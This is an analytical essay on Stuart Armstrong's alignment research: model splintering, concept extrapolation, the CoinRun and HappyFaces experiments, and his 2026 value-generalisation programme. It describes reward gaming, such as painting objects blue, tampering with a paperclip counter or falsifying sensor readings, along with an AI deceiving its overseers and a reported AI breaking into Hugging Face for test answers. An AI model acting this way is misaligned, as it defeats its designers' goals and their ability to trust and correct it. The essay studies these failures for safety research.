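Armstrong's example of a badly learned reward comes from an AI that sorts objects under the eye of a human who labels them by colour alone. The AI also notices shape, texture and glow, and might learn

*R* = cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red,

where each term counts the objects that have the feature. The weights add up to 1, so this is one of the refactorings of "count red", even though it has the colour backwards.

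| Object | Count red | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rube (red, smooth, dark cube) | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg (blue, furred, glowing egg) | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | −1 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 2 |

Armstrong says the minus sign causes no trouble when the AI can see only an object's colour, because given *Q*, a red object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube, so the AI expects the total to be 1. That is correct for an AI that only sorts objects, as long as they keep arriving in the usual two kinds. But an AI that could make or alter objects would produce blue cubes, because no other combination of the four features scores as high. It could double its score on a bin of rubes by painting them all blue.

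### Honour and happiness

Moral concepts can splinter in the same way. Armstrong imagines an ancient Greek AI that Homer has programmed to increase people's honour. Honour has since split into reputation, chastity, magnanimity, vengeance, credibility and several other things, although Armstrong thinks most people in honour cultures would have felt strongly that it was a single thing. He asks how Homer could best have extended the concept as it splintered. Telling Homer to use our concepts instead would not solve this, because ours will splinter too. Armstrong's slides for *"Generalised" Models* give the more recent example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose loyalties were strong but underdefined. Within a few years, Croatia and Yugoslavia were at war.

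Armstrong expects happiness to be the next concept to splinter. A happy person today probably has friends, good health, interesting thoughts and some freedom of action, and is a carbon-based life form with a continuous sense of identity. He is confident that being carbon-based isn't essential to the concept. He doesn't think there is a correct answer about continuity of identity, so people will have to choose. But he says some choices are clearly better than others, and that statues of happy people shouldn't count as happy people.

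The choice of where to draw a category's boundary matters more when the category defines an AI's reward than when it only describes things. In a later post, *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong considers people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. A psychologist who decides that they lack "true happiness" is only drawing a line between two categories. If the designers of an AI that maximises happiness draw the same line, the AI will act on it, and may freely sacrifice those people's happiness to its other goals.

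The same post distinguishes the splintering of a feature from the splintering of a reward. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 when a person clicks "I'm happy with that interaction" and 0 when the person clicks that they are disappointed. It then finds that people who click "happy" nearly always smile. The rewarded feature could now be either the click or the smile, but increasing one increases the other, so the reward itself hasn't splintered. The reward splinters when smiling people leave without filling in the survey, or bored people click at random.

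Armstrong also distinguishes correlations that fail because the AI has learned more from correlations that fail because of the AI's own actions. For example, an AI whose job includes enforcing the law will train while the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. Once it is powerful enough to influence the law, it can change what it has to enforce. Armstrong thinks such cases call for extra caution. This distinction improves on his 2018 post, which treated new situations and maximisers together.

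The idea may be too broad, a risk Armstrong acknowledged in 2020 when he warned that "cure-alls cure nothing". In his slides, he describes Goodhart's law as the splintering of "measure used = desired behaviour", and he applies the same analysis to most of AI safety, including the whole problem of building a friendly AI.

### An attempt to keep what nobody listed

Armstrong also tried to protect the features that designers forget to mention. His example is an AI trained to distinguish happy humans from sad ones, which ends up replacing humans with humanoid robots. The happy and sad examples in the training data were all human, so the reward doesn't penalize robots.

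His proposal adds a term that favours environments resembling the training data:

*R_M*(*e*) = log *Q*(*e*).

This is zero if *e* was certain and more negative the less probable *e* was. He suggests combining it with the original reward as (max *R* − *R*) × *R_M*, where max *R* is the highest reward in the training data.

The product's penalty for strangeness disappears when the reward reaches its maximum, and a maximiser pushes the reward towards that maximum. Suppose max *R* is 10 and the logarithms are natural. A typical outcome with *R* = 8 and *Q* = 0.1 scores 2 × (−2.3), or about −4.6. A bizarre outcome with *R* = 10 and *Q* = 0.0001 scores 0 × (−9.2), which is 0, so it wins. If *R* can exceed 10 in a new situation and the formula stays the same, the AI gains from strangeness. With *R* = 12 and *Q* = 0.0001, the score is (−2) × (−9.2), or about 18.4.

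Armstrong mentions another option, *R* + α*R_M*, where α is a positive constant. With α = 1, the typical outcome scores about 5.7 and the bizarre one about 0.8, which is the right order. But the bizarre outcome scores higher again if α is below about 0.29, and the training data doesn't determine what α should be. The scale for weighing loyalty against welfare raised the same difficulty.

Armstrong himself says the method is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If time is one of the features, everything that happens after training counts as abnormal. If all the people in the training data have something in common, the AI will penalise people who lack it. He suggests supplying more examples, such as robots labelled as negative cases. He also suggests letting chosen features go beyond their usual values, or letting features that are normally correlated vary independently. For example,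 a medical AI might learn from healthy people whose digestion and brains both work well. Its designers could let the two vary independently and tell the AI to concentrate on the brain.

Designers still have to choose which features the AI should preserve. Suppose an AI learns to drive by copying trips to the airport in which every passenger survived and every car was yellow. Armstrong points out that it has no reason to treat survival as more important than yellow paint. The designers must drop the requirement that the car be yellow and keep the requirement that passengers survive. This is easier than listing everything that matters, because a designer who forgets to drop a requirement will usually get an AI that is too cautious, such as one that refuses to drive a blue car. But the method can preserve only the features that the AI's model represents. If the model has no feature for whether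 a passenger is alive, *Q* can't penalise a passenger's death. Armstrong's advice to go back to the training model helps a little, since an AI that adds a feature later can check whether its old examples all shared it.

### Who does the splintering?

In *AI safety research problems in the AI GA framework*, an issue of his alignment research newsletter, Rohin Shah (2020) described splintering as a more formal way to look at the out-of-distribution problem, in which a system faces cases unlike its training data. He called ambiguity in such cases extremely important and fundamental to alignment, but said only that the new formalism "could be a fruitful approach" for people who want to work more formally. In his summary, "1 liter of gas" splinters into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. By Armstrong's definitions, this is only a refinement, which becomes splintering if some concept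 or reward has no single natural continuation in the new model. Armstrong nevertheless called Shah's summary a good one.

Koen Holtman, who works on safety designs for advanced AI, thought the link to the out-of-distribution problem was weak. He pointed out that if the classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is then shown white cats and black dogs, it is out of distribution, but its features and probabilities haven't changed. He therefore suggested that going out of distribution happens to a system, while splintering is something a learning system does to itself. Alternatively, splintering might have two causes.

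Armstrong replied by asking why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one case might apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. Designers might improve a system's surroundings or help it detect unfamiliar inputs to keep it from going out of distribution, whereas preventing it from splintering its own goals would mean changing how it learns. He agreed that the available responses, such as switching the system off, might be much the same once things had gone wrong. Armstrong was more interested in what the system could do for itself while it was still running.

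Armstrong could have answered the formal point in the exchange with his definition of refinement, which allows *E* to grow while *F* stays the same, as when a system moves from training to a wider test. Holtman's white cats fit that description, and "cat" then splinters between colour and species. But the person describing the classifier has enlarged *E*, while the classifier itself has detected no change and so can't request help. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong defined splintering as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone has built a goal, a definition that covers both of Holtman's causes.

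Holtman also suggested defining the reward only on features that directly represent sensor readings or commands to the machine's moving parts, and making sure that every later model includes those features. The reward would then keep its meaning through any refinement of the model. But as Holtman knew, an AI rewarded for the signal from a paperclip counter may tamper with the counter, because its reward depends on the signal and not on the number of paperclips.

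Finally, Holtman doubted that any measure of uncertainty could detect every dangerous situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detection would be a matter of degree, and that he was thinking about how to handle such situations automatically.

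## 2021 to 2026: concept extrapolation and value generalisation

Armstrong's account of model splintering mostly described a problem. He looked for a solution at Aligned AI, an Oxford company he founded with the researcher Rebecca Gorman. According to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, it is a benefit corporation that launched in February 2022. The founders called their solution concept extrapolation, which meant safely extending a concept, feature or goal from the setting in which people defined it to a more general one. They called this value extrapolation when the concept was a value or a goal. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong described value extrapolation as "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

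*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with the example of death. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart was easy to check for, and permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always came with it. A police AI that still used this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and would have to change the definition again if someone learned to rebuild brains. Aligned AI wanted machines that could revise concepts in this way, or at least notice when they needed to.

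### Lions and huskies

In the company's method, the AI first works out several goals that all fit its training data. It then chooses a safe one, acts cautiously with all of them in mind, or asks a person which one they meant.

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, describe Aligned AI's first test problem. In a set of labelled pictures, every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow, so a classifier could get all the labels right by using either the animal or the background. An ordinary neural network learns one of these methods, often whichever is easier. Aligned AI wanted an algorithm that would produce both classifiers, so that a person could choose between them by labelling a picture of a husky on sand.

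But there are usually far more than two candidates. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong described pictures of one digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either zero is enough to get the labels right, so hundreds of classifiers fit. Unlabelled pictures narrow them down by showing the AI which parts of a concept can vary separately. If the AI sees many pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits are separate features. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it will find different features.

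*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced the company's public test, *HappyFaces*, which works the same way. The labelled photographs show smiling people with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people with "SAD". In some of the unlabelled photographs, the word doesn't match the expression. The algorithm must produce one classifier for expressions and another for text. Two classifiers that both used the text would average 75%, because one would always be right and the other would be right half the time. The company's algorithm reached 92.5% when only a tenth of the unlabelled photographs were mismatched.

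Koen Holtman, who had questioned the definition of splintering in 2020, thought this looked more like a problem of sorting unlabelled data into groups. A program could sort the pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and try both ways of assigning the other two. This works because the designers know there are exactly two features to find, but they wouldn't know how many to look for with a concept like "good".

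Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated an apocryphal story about a Pentagon network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather. They trained an image model on tanks in bright light and forests in dim light. The model learned to detect brightness, so it failed on tanks in dim light and forests in bright light. Their algorithm then found a second classifier that recognised tanks. A person could tell which classifier was detecting tanks from just the two pictures on which they disagreed most.

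In 2026 Armstrong cautioned that a well-trained image model could probably pass such tests just because it has seen enough tanks, wolves and dogs in every kind of light and weather. The test pictures would then resemble its training data, and the model wouldn't have to generalise. A good score is evidence of extrapolation only when the test's designers control what the model has seen.

### The coin at the end of the level

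The company's best-known result comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. The agent learns by trial and error and gets a reward only for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and often missed it. They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

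Let *R* be the reward for getting the coin and *R*′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, the agent does both at the same moment, so *R* = *R*′. However long it trains on those levels, the agent can't learn which reward its designers intended.

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tried to solve this with ACE, the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The agent first learned from the ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and no reward, moving mainly right and saving what it saw in the first 50 time-steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, corresponding to *R* and *R*′.

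One version, the "prudent" agent, maximised the average of the two. The team allowed the other version one bit of human feedback, in which a person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the right one. That agent then trained for 100,000 time-steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of *R* as the reward. The baseline was an agent that moved right at random, sometimes jumping.

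| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper calls the last result a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, but that figure compares the two agents' margins over the baseline. The ACE agent got about a fifth more coins than the standard agent and still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The recordings are more persuasive than the percentages. In one level, the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent goes back for it.

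The comparison also favours ACE, since the standard agent had no practice on the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent would do with the same practice and the true reward, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 28% comes from a poor estimate of the goal and how much from poor play. They tested one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

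CoinRun also has an easier fix. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that if the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere. ACE is useful only where designers can't supply such varied examples, perhaps because, unlike in CoinRun, they don't know which features will stop occurring together.

### Choosing between candidates

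Armstrong told AXRP that asking a human to choose the right goal was only a stopgap for current systems, though critics often assumed he was relying on it. The larger challenge was to get the AI to consider the right goal at all. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its data is to make more such videos. If the AI also considers that its designers may have wanted happy people, Armstrong thinks most of the problem is solved.

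The AI could then pursue both goals. He suggested adding the logarithms of the two rewards. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, and making a happy person or a video takes one unit. A plain average of the rewards is 50 whether the AI makes 100 videos and no happy people or 50 of each. The sum of logarithms is highest at 50 of each, and it falls without limit as either number approaches zero. The choice of units, which was a problem when adding welfare to loyalty, also no longer matters. Doubling one reward adds the same amount to every option's score, so the ranking stays the same.

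But someone must still decide where zero is, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The option with 12 for welfare and −5 for loyalty would have no score. Caution also means using half of the resources on videos nobody wanted.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a harder case, in which someone has always wanted a high bank balance. The data fits that goal, but it also fits wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Once the blockchain is that long, the two goals are exact opposites, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong called his mixture a placeholder and said that an AI should ignore such reversals unless people's behaviour or stated wishes hinted at them. That is sensible, but it again requires judging which continuations are natural, which his 2020 definition had left open.

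Larsen's worry was instead that he couldn't see how to combine the method with deep learning, because producing a correct statement of human goals doesn't make a neural network adopt them. The CoinRun result partly answers this in a small game, since the agent trained on a reward it had inferred itself.

### The 2026 programme

In August 2026 Armstrong announced a research programme on value generalisation, an AI's ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither it nor people have met. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, posted on 31 August, Armstrong (2026) said he needed investment or grants, a small research team and a modest amount of computing power.

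Armstrong distinguishes naive, guided and explicit generalisation. In naive generalisation, a system applies its existing categories to new cases, as when a classifier whose training images show wolves only on snow labels any animal on a light background a wolf. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it. In explicit generalisation, the system extends concepts robustly by itself, much as people do, and human oversight helps but isn't essential. Armstrong doubts that guidance will be enough, because people have to supply the judgements that the AI failed to make. Although the AI might eventually learn to make them, it might first learn to deceive its overseers.

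Armstrong had already traced most alignment failures to splintering, and he now describes them as failures of generalisation. On this view, Goodhart's law applies when someone defines a proxy in one environment and an AI treats it as a target in another. Franklin and colleagues describe an AI that is supposed to reduce carbon dioxide but learns to falsify the sensor readings that determine its reward. Their example closely resembles Holtman's paperclip counter.

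Armstrong also argues that an optimising AI will seek out cases in which its score and the real goal diverge. An option can score highly just because its score is inaccurate, and the largest errors are likely to be in strange situations. His earlier post *AI safety as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails* uses complexity as an example. At present, complex things and things people value overlap a good deal. An AI that maximised complexity would add complex but worthless things until the two no longer overlapped much.

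Armstrong thinks that having the AI follow the uncoerced wishes of a well-informed person would not avoid the problem, because "uncoerced" has the same difficulty. An AI that points a gun at someone is coercing them. But if a child is about to die and there is no time to explain, the parents would want the AI to tell them, even though this puts them under enormous pressure. They would not want it to have arranged the danger or let it develop. Deciding what counts as coercion therefore depends on much of the rest of what people value.

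He reports a similar experience with his own earlier work on AIs that are indifferent to being switched off. Such an AI won't try to stop anyone from pressing its off button, but it might melt the button to make a commemorative coin. He concludes from cases like these that researchers can't divide alignment into simpler problems unless they first solve generalisation, or accept very limited AIs.

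The programme has three stages. In the first, the AI recognises when a situation is new in a way that matters to its values, and stops. A blue car is new to an AI that has seen only yellow ones, but that difference shouldn't matter. In the second, the AI can work out which concepts are relevant to the situation, so it can ask a person a useful question. In the third, the AI extends the values itself and needs less and less help. The first stage would be useful even if the others failed, though it already requires some judgement about what people value.

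Armstrong expects the work to make AIs more capable as well as better aligned. To extend "smiling" to "true happiness", an AI has to learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain states and what people report, and how each of these could be changed. An AI that can do this for happiness can do it for almost any other goal. He says he will look for methods that don't make AIs more capable, but he isn't optimistic.

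Armstrong wants to go ahead anyway because he thinks AIs can become very powerful without explicit generalisation but can't become aligned without it. If someone must add it eventually, he would prefer to add it to a weak system. He also favours a company over an academic project, since a company can keep dangerous results private. He admits that investors will push the company to sell those results, and that he doesn't expect to be immune to the pressure. His proposed safeguards include an ethics board with power over the riskier research.

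Armstrong's long-term hope is a "pre-aligned" AI, whose moral concepts would improve as it learned more about the world. For example, a fraudster might persuade it to polish some emails. As it learned more, it would realise that the emails were being used to cheat real people and refuse to help, so the fraudster would have to keep it ignorant. This depends on the AI's moral concepts developing correctly. If they developed wrongly, a more capable AI would have more ways to act on the mistake.

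### A small pale fellow

Armstrong argues that language models lack what he calls strong generalisation, the mix of abilities that lets people plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on. One of his illustrations is a prompt he gave to a Claude model, based on the story of Diogenes and the plucked chicken. In the prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. Listener A grabs "one of his fellows", B, by the neck and argues that B isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener says B fits the definition. Armstrong asks the model who is right.

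Claude's answer agreed with the second listener. It noted the resemblance to the story about Plato and advised A to look for a plucked bird instead, but didn't raise the possibility that B might be one. Armstrong regards this as a failure at the second stage of his programme, which is choosing the right concepts to describe a situation.

Armstrong's evidence is only an anecdote about one answer from one model. He admits that the prompt was misleading and doesn't say how people answered it, though many would surely have assumed that B was a person. One commenter pointed out that anyone watching Diogenes would see a chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. Armstrong agreed that a system for describing scenes could solve this case, but he expected such systems to fail in others.

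### Skill at tasks

His broader evidence is that language models do well on benchmarks but cannot transfer this success to the real world. He wrote that AI still feels on the verge of general intelligence, as it did in 2022. Results published three months later make this hard to defend.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. The model still fell short on most projects, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year is the kind of transfer that Armstrong said was missing.

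The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The problem had been open since 1859, so the model can't have learned the proof from its training data. Armstrong had described language models as remixing their data "in non-trivial ways". If that description covers this proof, remixing can achieve much more than he implied.

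However, he had already said that the programme doesn't depend on his view of language models. If they do begin to generalise strongly, he thinks the programme becomes more urgent, because researchers will have less time to build values into them. It also has fewer drawbacks, since it can't give AIs an ability they already have.

Skill at tasks also doesn't ensure that an AI will extend values well. A computer can check every step of a proof, and a client can reject a bad design, but there is no comparable way to check whether an AI has extended "suffering" correctly to a new kind of mind. An AI can drop a scientific concept that stops being useful, as biologists dropped vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force, but an AI instructed to prevent human suffering mustn't drop "suffering" just because it has found a better way to predict events. The November results therefore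 weaken Armstrong's account of what language models can do much more than they weaken his case for working on values.

### Whether AIs already have our concepts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed that the structure of the world leads many different kinds of mind to much the same concepts, because a fairly small summary of a thing, such as a tree, contains most of the information needed to predict its effects elsewhere. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true of the concepts behind human values, an AI may already have something close to our idea of a person or of happiness, and designers would only need to indicate which concept they mean.

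Armstrong's own method relies on a milder version of this. In the AXRP interview, he said it should be much easier to fit videos of happy people to actual human happiness than to stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. An AI with a good model of the world would therefore have the right goal near the top of its list. He called this a strong belief that he hadn't proved.

Image models don't always learn human categories by themselves, but people can sometimes teach them. Google DeepMind (2025) found that many vision models organise concepts differently from people. In one model's internal map, animals, food and furniture were jumbled together, but they separated clearly after further training to bring the model closer to human judgements. "Kindness" may be harder to teach than "furniture", since people disagree about it more.

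A commenter on Armstrong's 2026 posts argued more directly that language models' values should extend about as far as ours do, because the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains human values as well as knowledge. For the same reason, the models should become uncertain in roughly the situations where people would have to stop and think. On this view, language models start out with the whole web of connotations, including the features nobody has listed, because people used the words with all those features in mind.

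This is a serious challenge to the 2018 argument, which concerned an AI built from a rule or a set of labelled examples. It would also meet much of Armstrong's own standard, that an AI should extend values at least as well as a person would. He answers that an AI could know what people would want without having it as a goal. For example, a model could describe exactly what a good nurse would do and still pursue something else.

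The commenter partly agrees. People care about being known as good and behave less well when they think nobody is watching, so a model that learned from them may do the same. Later training can also damage the values it learned from them. Another commenter cited an AI model that had broken into the website Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. If human text already supplies the values, the main challenge is to keep later training from narrowing them to success at the current task. Armstrong would instead build a separate mechanism for extending values and make it part of the AI's goals from the start.
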